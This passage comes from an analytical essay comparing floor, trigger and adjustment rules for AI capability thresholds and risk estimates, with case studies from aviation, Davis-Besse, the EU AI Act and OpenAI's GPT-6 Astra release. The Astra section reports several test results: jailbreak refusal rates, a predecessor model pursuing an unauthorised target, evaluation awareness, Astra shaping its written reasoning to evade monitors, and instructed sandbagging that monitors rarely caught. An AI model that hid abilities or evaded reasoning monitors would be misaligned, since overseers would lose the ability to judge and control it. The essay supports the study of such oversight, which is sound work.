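which meets the target, and a manufacturer can realistically measure a rate of one in 100,000. The weak point is the assumption of independence. If 1 percent of one part's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, such as a shared power supply, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 10 million per hour, a hundred times the limit. The single-failure rule therefore guards against a wrong failure rate for one part, and the probability target still catches designs with several unreliable ones. An aircraft has to satisfy both conditions, so a warning from either is enough to require a change. This is the floor that an estimate can raise.

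The floor still depends on correct classification. A flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had classed a malfunction as less than catastrophic, so the single-failure rule did not apply. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The equivalent mistake in AI would be judging a dangerous model to be below the threshold.

Regulators also make exceptions where no design could comply. For instance, they accept that a bursting engine disc may be catastrophic, but require designers to minimise the danger. The exception is written into the rules, so a manufacturer can't create a new one with a favourable calculation for its own aircraft.

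### The case for a floor and the case against

The main argument for a floor is that outsiders can check it. They need to know only whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards work. To check a risk estimate, they would have to examine assumptions about attackers, defences and access, any of which might be wrong by a large factor. If a developer multiplies five inputs and each is too optimistic by a factor of two, the estimate is 32 times too low, even though each input may look reasonable. Bank regulators have a similar worry, so they set a floor on capital that a bank's own risk models cannot lower.

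With a floor, a developer also knows in advance which safeguards to build. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready for Opus 4 partly because it had known for some time that a later model would probably need them. Even version 3.0 lists the "forcing function" among the old policy's successes. A developer that expects to negotiate over the estimate has less reason to start early.

However, a threshold is only a proxy for risk, and a floor applies in full even where the proxy is poor. The two dyes are an extreme case. Supporters can reply that a floor may be worth having if it is right often enough. In the example of 100 models, safeguards for those that only the threshold flagged were worthwhile if a missed danger was more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. But a benefit on average doesn't justify applying the floor to a class of cases where the threshold is reliably wrong. An exception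 for the whole class, like the one Congress made for pesticides, is a better remedy there.

Fixed safeguards can also go out of date, as Anthropic argued. Attackers change their methods, and a list from 2024 may leave out the most useful defence of 2026. A policy can allow substitutes that give equal protection, as version 2.2 did for interim measures. Someone then has to judge whether the protection is equal, but that is a narrower question than how large the total risk of a catastrophe is.

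The best-supported objection to a floor is that it creates pressure to rewrite the threshold. If an estimate cannot relax the safeguards, a developer that finds them too burdensome will try to change the threshold instead. Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and revised it again in February, April and July 2026. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

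Not every revision is a retreat. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model previously had to be able to "significantly help" a capable team and must now be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, which raises the bar. But the threshold now covers weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old one covered only harm far beyond that, which lowers it. Most of the recent revisions also came after the company had given up the strict floor, which suggests that some of them reflect the difficulty of defining the ability. A change log at least makes revisions visible, whereas an optimistic input in an unpublished estimate may go unnoticed. A delay between a revision and its first use would make it harder to tailor a threshold to a model that is about to launch.

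### Model A under a floor rule

Under a floor rule, Model A needs the full safeguards even though its estimated risk, 2 in 100,000 a year, is a fifth of the limit. Because the model goes only to vetted laboratories, the developer might propose replacing some of the safeguards with other controls, as version 2.2 allowed for trusted users. It would have to show that these controls protect as well as the required safeguards, not just that the risk stays under the limit.

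Whether the extra safeguards are worth their cost depends largely on how far one trusts the estimate. Suppose they halve the risk, and take the same invented sums as before, 30 million dollars a year for the safeguards and a trillion dollars for the harm from a mass-casualty event. If the estimate is correct, they prevent an expected loss of

1/100,000 × 1 trillion dollars = 10 million dollars a year

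so they cost three times what they save. If the estimate is ten times too low, the true risk is 2 in 10,000, twice the limit, and they save 100 million. Let q be the probability that the estimate is ten times too low, and suppose that it is otherwise correct. The safeguards then pay for themselves if

10 × (1 − q) + 100 × q > 30

or when q is above about 22 percent. For a biological attack it would be hard to argue that the chance of a tenfold error is much below that.

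## The threshold as a trigger for fuller risk analysis

Under a trigger rule, the risk analysis done after a model crosses the threshold determines which safeguards the model needs and whether the company can release it. Model A's risk estimate, which made no difference under a floor, could therefore exempt it from the extra safeguards.

### From a cheap screen to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a 2023 policy, sets out the whole sequence. It tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement abilities, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if its abilities significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if they create an unprecedented one.

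Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI first screens it with a set of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. On a test of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the indicative threshold is 31 percent, which about one expert in five would beat. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 56 percent, or 63 percent when its refusals were counted as correct to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide.

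The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. It can instead ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders. A score above the indicative threshold doesn't determine the decision, because the group weighs all the evidence.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm and match each with safeguards. They also decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what minimum result they will accept. They assess the residual risk in their report. The advisory group can then recommend release, request more tests or propose tighter conditions. It also considers what competitors have already released, so its judgement is partly about marginal risk. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without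 the group. The board can reverse that decision.

This rule sets two minimum requirements as well as triggering an analysis. A High model needs security controls of a set standard whatever the analysis finds. For a Critical model, the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But release still depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and deciding that takes an analysis.

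### The Frontier Model Forum's two thresholds

OpenAI's sequence follows the two-threshold practice that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The Forum calls the first threshold, for dangerous ability, an "enabling capability threshold", and the second, for the risk that remains after safeguards, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold". To judge whether a model meets the second, developers consider the model's abilities, the expected strength of the safeguards and society's resilience. The Forum argues that this order keeps developers from spending money on safeguards too early, yet gives them a definite signal to start work on them.

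The member companies word the second threshold differently. Meta rates the risk as moderate, high or critical, depending partly on whether it plans a closed, limited or open-weights release. Amazon considers whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks. Neither wording includes a number, and OpenAI's doesn't either. Under a trigger rule, the decision therefore depends on what "appropriately" or "sufficiently" means, rather than on test scores that outsiders can dispute.

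### What makes an analysis quantitative

Most AI risk estimates are qualitative, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and the numerical ones usually come from expert opinion instead of records of past failures. An analysis based on expert opinion is still quantitative if it gives a probability for a stated harm over a stated period, with a range of uncertainty, and compares that probability with a limit fixed in advance. Test scores alone do not meet these conditions, even if a report contains hundreds of them.

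The invented figures for Models A and B are each the product of three inputs for a single route to harm. If there were several routes, analysts would add up their products. The sum is the expected number of disasters a year, which is almost the same as the yearly probability of a disaster when the sum is small. Analysts should also say where each input came from, so that a critic can change one and see whether the decision changes.

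### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI followed this sequence publicly in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. The announcement cited recent internal tests and expert assessments but gave no scores.

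That doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and to extend automatic monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk.

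OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research tasks were still on hold on August 18. The new monitoring was adding roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. The threshold caused only part of the slowdown. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

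It is debatable whether this amounted to the halt described in the 2025 framework, because OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new requirements. OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on August 18. OpenAI was therefore developing safeguards for a Critical model while deciding whether it had one.

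#### The evidence for the Critical verdict

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI gave this result limited weight because Astra might have been trained on material about the flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days during the testing.

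OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further tests in which experts supervised Astra as it attacked real software but could not offer ideas or direct its research. The model took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections, though the experts later found that the browser version it attacked lacked some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took no more than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control.

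An outside tester, Irregular, had more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in attacks on real software and hardware, the model's success rate on the "hard" challenges was 39 percent, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model solved none of the seven "elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One browser and one operating system are also fewer than the "many" systems in OpenAI's definition. Despite this doubt, OpenAI decided that the model had crossed the threshold. A trigger rule makes that decision easier, because OpenAI can still release a model that has crossed.

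#### The evidence for the safeguards

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considered both harm from criminals using the model and harm the model might cause on its own initiative.

The main published figure on protection against misuse was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI added classifiers and account checks, and initially restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new ones that produced help with attacks, and the company added mitigations.

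To see what the model might do on its own initiative, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting target in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after that target in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. In a separate simulation of coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8 percent of tasks, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

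OpenAI released the model on September 3 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Astra could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 percent of cases, up from 48 percent. This finding weakens one of the safeguards, because the case for release relied partly on a new system that reads the model's reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour. The system also checks the model's actions, which are harder to disguise.

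### A judgement in place of a probability

Neither the September 1 announcement nor the system card's section on the Preparedness Framework gives a probability of severe harm. OpenAI used a qualitative judgement of the residual risk instead, which the framework allowed because it requires only an "assessment" of that risk. OpenAI's internal safeguards report is more detailed than the public summary, but outsiders cannot check it.

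| What a quantitative analysis needs | What OpenAI published for Astra |
|---|---|
| A stated harm and period | Three scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into financial systems. No period |
| Serious attempts a year | No figure |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | Test results for separate safeguards, but no overall figure |
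| Chance that the model's help leads to severe harm | No figure |
| Risk limit | "Sufficiently minimize" |

The refusal rate cannot fill these gaps. OpenAI measured it on deliberately difficult prompts, with the other safeguards switched off. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 percent

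Suppose a monitor blocks 95 percent of what the model fails to refuse, a figure invented for this example. The chance of success falls to about 0.4 percent for one attempt and 4 percent for ten, but it is still 35 percent for a hundred. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many attempts an attacker can make before OpenAI closes the account. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, and one successful prompt is far from a catastrophe. A risk estimate would have to account for both.

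Even a wide range for the risk would have shown how far it was from a limit, if OpenAI had set one. OpenAI could object that numbers for events with no history would give a false impression of precision, but Murray and colleagues had already built nine numerical models of cyberattack risk by 2025, though their inputs were uncertain. OpenAI could also object that details of the weak points would help attackers, but that concern applies more to the details than to a final range.

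### When the analysis gives no clear answer

A trigger rule needs a default for when the analysis is inconclusive. OpenAI's advisory group recommends release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, which suggests that an inconclusive result should hold the model back. However, the company's leadership can accept the remaining risk.

The default matters a lot. In the example of 100 models, 35 trigger the fuller analysis, and 8 of those are dangerous. Suppose a third of the analyses are inconclusive, at the same rate for dangerous and safe models, and the rest are as accurate as before.

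| If the analysis is inconclusive | Missed dangers (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Treat the model as cleared | 6.3 | 1.8 |

Adding safeguards is the better default for unclear cases if a missed danger is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule then sets a minimum level of safeguards for those cases, and the developer has no incentive to leave the analysis unfinished. But if most analyses of catastrophic risk are inconclusive, most models that cross the threshold will get the extra safeguards anyway, after the developer has done the extra work of analysis.

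### Analysis while a release is waiting

OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to finding the safeguards sufficient, and released the model two days later. On September 1 it had declined to give a specific release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards when it announced that they were sufficient. The AI Security Institute had too little time to analyze in depth how well people could monitor Astra, and did not finish testing the model as an agent. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests.

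Accounts also conflict over who had the time and authority to do the analysis. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

None of this shows the decision was wrong. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, at considerable cost, and limited access to the most dangerous abilities. A floor would not remove the time pressure either, since a developer can also rush safeguards, though outsiders could detect rushed safeguards more easily than a rushed analysis. A developer could reduce this problem by committing, before the analysis begins, to a list of tests and a minimum period for outside testing. It could also publish the analysis some weeks before release, so that critics have a chance to influence the decision.

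### Models that never reach the analysis

Any danger that the screen misses goes unstudied. OpenAI did not require tests for Critical biological ability on GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model it added to the family on September 22, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the High level. This was a reasonable way to reduce testing, but it means that the verdict on Luna depends on the older model's test results being right.

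The threshold itself can also be uncertain. In one test of Critical biological ability, models predict which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528 against an indicative threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI describes as preliminary. If OpenAI had chosen 0.5, Astra would have exceeded it, and the advisory group would have had a reason to look more closely. Astra was well below the threshold on the other three tests, so the verdict might have been the same.

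A screen also fails if the model hides what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal this, a monitor that read its reasoning noticed in fewer than 11 percent of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its abilities when instructed to, but not that it is inclined to do so on its own.

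The best reply is that a threshold can be set lower when it is a trigger than when it is a floor, because a safe model flagged by mistake gets an analysis instead of a full set of safeguards. Suppose a lower threshold flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 45 of the 90 safe ones. If the later analysis has the same error rates as before, the average number of dangerous models missed falls from 4.4 to 3.7, and the average number of safe models judged dangerous rises from 2.7 to 4.5. Analysts study 54 models instead of 35. Under a floor, the same threshold would impose extra safeguards on all 45 safe models. If the threshold were low enough to flag every model, the developer would analyse them all and would be following the estimate alone.

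Developers can also begin the analysis before a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI is already preparing four scenarios for Critical biological risk, and it held a two-day workshop on the subject with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts. Starting early helps with dangers that the company expects.

### Models A and B under a trigger rule

Model A crosses the threshold, so its developer must carry out the full analysis. The estimated risk is a fifth of the limit, so the developer can release the model to the vetted laboratories without the extra safeguards.

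That conclusion depends on which figure the rule uses. Suppose the analysts are 90 percent sure that the true risk is within a factor of ten of their central estimate, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The risk then has about a one in eight chance of being above the limit. A rule based on the central estimate would clear the model, but a rule that requires 95 percent confidence that the risk is below the limit would not. The developer should choose between these rules before it sees the result.

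The analysis also shows how much room for error there is, which a bare finding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk would not. Model A would reach the limit if its safeguards failed 10 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, or if serious attempts rose from one every ten years to one every two. Its clearance should therefore lapse if the developer widens access. Similarly, under OpenAI's framework, a significant change in how the company offers a model can require a new assessment.

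Model B stays below the threshold, so the analysis never starts. Better testing might not change that, because most of Model B's risk comes from the number of people who can use it and the weakness of its safeguards, not from unusually dangerous help. OpenAI's framework suggests fine-tuning a model during tests if the company plans to release its weights, since an attacker could do the same, but this might only reveal more ability. A developer could add any plan to release a capable model's weights as a second trigger. It would have to run the analysis before the release, because it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

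## Letting a risk estimate relax or tighten the requirements

Under an adjustment rule, the default requirements depend on whether a model crosses the capability threshold, and a risk estimate can relax or tighten them. If nobody produces a convincing estimate, the default stays in force. A trigger rule needs a separate provision for that case because it leaves the decision to the later analysis. An adjustment rule can also cover models below the threshold, since a risk estimate above the limit can add safeguards that the threshold alone would not require.

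### Three variants

An unrestricted rule lets the estimate change the requirements in either direction, so the threshold matters only for models whose risk nobody has estimated. Under a tightening-only rule, the threshold sets minimum requirements, which an estimate can raise.

The third variant lets a risk estimate relax the requirements only within set bounds and on stronger evidence. For instance, a developer might have to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is under the limit, and some safeguards might stay in place whatever the evidence. The bounds can also restrict how far the requirements fall, as the floor on bank capital does.

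In the example of 100 models, the threshold flags 2.4 dangerous models and 24.3 safe ones that the risk estimate does not. An unrestricted rule would exempt all of them from extra safeguards. Suppose a stricter review would exempt half of the safe ones but only a fifth of the dangerous ones.

| Variant | Missed dangers (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3 | 9 |
| Tightening only | 0.6 | 33.3 |
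| Relaxing only, after the stricter review | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| Tightening freely, relaxing after the stricter review | 1.1 | 21.2 |

The combination in the last row is better than both the tightening-only rule and the unrestricted rule when a missed danger is between about 6 and 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The unrestricted rule is better below that range, and the tightening-only rule is better above it. But the combination's advantage depends on a review that can tell dangerous models from safe ones. If the review exempted the same share of both, one of the two simpler rules would always do at least as well.

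### How American nuclear regulators limit a relaxation

American nuclear power regulation uses a detailed version of the third variant. A reactor's licence depends largely on meeting fixed engineering requirements, such as how often the operator must test a valve. An operator that considers a requirement unnecessary can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change it, and can support the request with a probabilistic risk assessment. In this assessment, analysts list the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor's core, estimate how often each would happen, and add up these estimates to get the core damage frequency.

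NRC staff judge these requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It contains five principles:

1. The change meets current regulations, unless the operator is explicitly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that safety does not depend on any single one.
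3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects of the change.

The numerical bands belong to the fourth principle.

| Change in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| A decrease | It satisfies the fourth principle |
| An increase below 1 in a million | The NRC will consider it, usually without a figure for the plant's total |
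| An increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will consider it only if the total is reasonably shown to be under 1 in 10,000 |
| An increase above 1 in 100,000 | The NRC would not normally consider it |

A second set of bands, ten times stricter, covers accidents that quickly release a large amount of radioactive material. A request should satisfy both sets. The boundaries are deliberately approximate, and staff examine a request more closely as its figures approach a boundary.

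The operator must show that its methods and data are good enough for the decision. It must compare the mean of its estimates with the bands and check that other reasonable assumptions would not change the conclusion. The NRC looks at the cumulative effect of past changes, so an operator cannot obtain a large relaxation through a series of small ones. If a request combines several changes, the operator should not offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst steam-generator tube, with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes.

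The NRC acknowledges that it could have relaxed its requirements further, for example by letting operators drop any measure that was not needed for adequate protection and did little to reduce risk. It chose to allow only small increases in risk because the estimates are uncertain and because new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to AI, where analysts have far less experience.

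### "Risk-informed" and "risk-based"

The NRC defined its terms in a white paper attached to Vietti-Cook's *Staff Requirements* (1999), a memorandum from the agency's secretary. In a "risk-based" approach, decisions rest solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment. The NRC does not endorse this for reactors because the assessments are too uncertain, particularly because they may be incomplete. Analysts cannot put a probability on a failure that nobody has thought of. Defence in depth gives some protection against such failures, since a second barrier may hold even if the first fails for an unforeseen reason.

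In a "risk-informed" approach, the risk estimate is one consideration among several. Staff can use it to remove unnecessary caution from a requirement, or to find where requirements are not cautious enough and justify new ones. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a change can fall in the lowest risk band and still fail because it removes a layer of protection. A rule that let the estimate adjust requirements without restriction would be risk-based, because the estimate would decide every disputed case.

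### The postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

The best-known test of this approach began in spring 2001, when inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed large cracks around several nozzles in the lid of a reactor vessel. If a crack extends far enough around a nozzle, the nozzle can break off and let cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting longer. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002.

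Davis-Besse's operating conditions allowed no leakage through the nozzles, but NRC staff thought it was probably leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and FirstEnergy had not recently examined all of Davis-Besse's. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the US Congress's auditors, the NRC nevertheless believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown. Only a shutdown could have provided that proof. NRC (2004), a reply to the auditors' draft, disputes this account and notes that there were no legal objections to the shutdown order staff had drafted.

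The NRC used the 1.174 guide to decide, although the guide was written for licence changes, not shutdowns. In mid-September the staff concluded that the plant met only the first of the guide's five principles. At the end of November FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted and dropped the order. It later learned that the operator would have other duties.

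#### Which figure belonged in the bands

The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle failure would cause a serious loss of cooling water. FirstEnergy supplied the probability that such a loss would damage the core, about 1 in 370. Together these give

0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4 in 100,000 a year

For the seven extra weeks, the NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 5 in a million. (Seven fifty-seconds of the yearly figure is in fact nearer 7 in a million.)

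GAO compared the yearly rate with the bands and found it was more than five times the level above which the NRC would not normally consider a request. The NRC replied that nobody had proposed running the plant in that condition for a year. Averaged over a year, the increase was about 5 in a million, which falls in the middle band. The plant's ordinary core damage frequency was between 4 and 6.6 in 100,000, so the total would also have stayed under 1 in 10,000.

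The NRC's method measures the added chance of an accident, but it can make almost any danger acceptable if the period is short enough. A reactor with an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year could run for three days and stay in the middle band. A separate NRC guideline, for taking safety equipment out of service, is meant to prevent such brief periods of very high risk. Davis-Besse's estimate was ten times that guideline's limit. GAO treated this as further evidence against the decision, while the NRC said the guideline did not apply.

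An AI developer could have the same dispute over a two-week trial release. Its precedence rule should therefore specify whether the risk limit applies to the rate during the trial, to the average over a year, or to both.

#### What the inspection revealed

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February 2002 and found three cracked nozzles, about as the NRC had expected. In March it also found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid. Boric acid from the leaking water had eaten through six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

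The risk estimate left out corrosion and covered only cracks running around a nozzle, although cracks along its length could also leak acid onto the lid. GAO's consultants also criticised the NRC for not analysing the estimate's uncertainty, which they believed was large enough to make its value questionable. An internal NRC memo had already concluded in 1994 that leaking water could corrode a reactor lid, but that it would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength. FirstEnergy later concluded that the nozzle beside the cavity had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

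The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that, over the year before the discovery, the plant's faults had added 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage. This included two faults besides the damaged lid: debris could have blocked the water intake for emergency cooling or disabled the high-pressure pumps. The damaged lid alone added more than 1 in 10,000. Since these figures cover a whole year, the fairest comparison is with the earlier yearly estimate of 5.4 in 100,000, not the seven-week one. That estimate was too low by a factor of at least 1.8 for the lid alone and about 110 for all three faults together.

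Both inputs to the 2001 estimate contributed to the larger error. The later analysis implies about a 1 in 5 chance that cooling water would have escaped during the year through a break of any size, roughly ten times the 2001 figure for a medium-sized break. It also implies that such an escape would have been about ten times as likely to damage the core as the 2001 estimate assumed.

#### What the reviewers and the NRC concluded

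GAO said it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had kept so few records and did not give a written assessment until a year later. Officials gave different accounts of the estimate's role. Some said they had relied largely on it, while one had ignored it when recommending the delay. Another had wanted a shutdown because the data were too weak to show that a nozzle failure was unlikely enough.

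According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the NRC's inspector general attributed the delay largely to concern about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, and the agency's chairman sharply criticised that conclusion. GAO found nothing in the records to confirm or refute the inspector general's finding.

The NRC defended both the decision and risk-informed regulation. It argued that any risk assessment depends on accurate information from the operator, and that its staff understood FirstEnergy had been removing acid deposits from the lid. None of the six similar reactors with leaks had corroded, because the leaks had left only small amounts of dry crystals. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* added that the agency would have required a shutdown if it had known about the leak or the damage. It also pointed out that an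 inspection on December 31 would have found the same corrosion.

That last point is probably right, but it shows only that the delay did little to cause the cavity. FirstEnergy still ran a badly damaged reactor for seven more weeks. The point about inaccurate information is stronger, but it also supports keeping some requirements that no estimate can relax, because if an operator's information is wrong, an estimate that uses it will probably be wrong too.

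The NRC's best argument is that it used engineering judgement as well as the risk figure, a combination it regards as an advantage of its approach. Its experts on cracking gave more weight to the remaining strength of even the worst cracked nozzles at other plants. But the staff had applied the same combination in September and found that the plant failed four of the five principles. GAO found no formal analysis of how FirstEnergy's offer had changed that result. In its later assessment, the NRC judged that defence in depth was satisfied because it considered all three barriers against a release of radiation, including the reactor vessel, "intact and reliable".

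Davis-Besse is weak evidence against bounded relaxation, because the NRC did not clearly enforce the bounds. If failing any one principle had been enough to block the request, the staff's September findings would have led to a refusal unless new evidence from FirstEnergy changed them. GAO noted that the version of the guide then in force did not specify whether any principle took precedence. The 2018 version asks operators to ensure that a change meets all five, though staff still have considerable discretion in judging whether it does.

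The burden of proof also mattered. Under the guide, an operator must justify relaxing a requirement, but at Davis-Besse, according to GAO, the NRC thought it had to prove there was a leak. That gave the operator an advantage, and an AI developer has the same one if it can keep its model on the market until someone proves the model dangerous.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act also allows changes in both directions, but its default depends on how much computation was used to train a model. *Article 51*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This classifies it as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. Systemic risk here means a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights,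 that is specific to the most capable models.

Computation is easier to measure than ability, and a company can often predict it before training ends. But it is a poorer guide to danger, since a more efficient training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. The European Commission can change the computation threshold to allow for such improvements. This weakness is also a good reason to let companies contest the result.

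The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the company can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are not good enough, the Commission must reject them and the classification stands. The company therefore has the burden of proof, as in the NRC's guide.

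Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company's arguments must also show from the model's capabilities that there is no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The company can therefore rebut the presumption with better evidence about what the model can do, but probably not with a risk estimate that is low because few people will have access, such as when the model is offered only to vetted customers.

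The European Commission can tighten the requirements by designating a model that the presumption does not cover. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the high-impact group. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

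The power to designate is harder to use than the right to contest. A company whose model is above the computation threshold knows about the model and has a commercial reason to use the right. A company whose model is below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone unless the model has high-impact capabilities on some other measure, so the European Commission or the panel may have to discover the danger themselves.

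These rules appear to be stable so far. The official text of Article 52, consolidated to July 27, 2026, shows no changes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reprints Article 51 from the same consolidated version, and the opening of its classification test is also unchanged. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any company has successfully contested the presumption, because Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it accepts or rejects.

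### Models A and B under each variant

| Variant | Model A (crossed, estimate within the limit) | Model B (not crossed, estimate above the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Ordinary safeguards | Extra safeguards |
| Tightening only | Extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |
| Relaxing only, within bounds | Some or all of the extra safeguards | Ordinary safeguards |
| Tightening freely, relaxing within bounds | Some or all of the extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |

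The bounds determine how many safeguards Model A's developer could drop. Suppose a regulator adopted the NRC's bands for AI, and the extra safeguards would halve Model A's risk, from 2 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. Waiving them would then add 1 in 100,000 a year, and the NRC would not normally consider a request that added more than that.

However, the NRC uses the mean, and Model A's figures are central estimates. With the tenfold uncertainty assumed earlier for the trigger rule, the mean is about 2.7 times the central estimate. The increase in risk becomes 2.7 in 100,000, so the regulator would normally refuse the full waiver, even though the total risk is still under the limit. The developer could ask to drop only the safeguards that provide about a third of the risk reduction, which would add 0.9 in 100,000. It would also have to show that the remaining safeguards gave enough layers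 of protection.

Under a rule like the EU's, Model A would probably get no relaxation. Its risk estimate is low because access is limited and its filters are good, not because the model lacks the dangerous capability.

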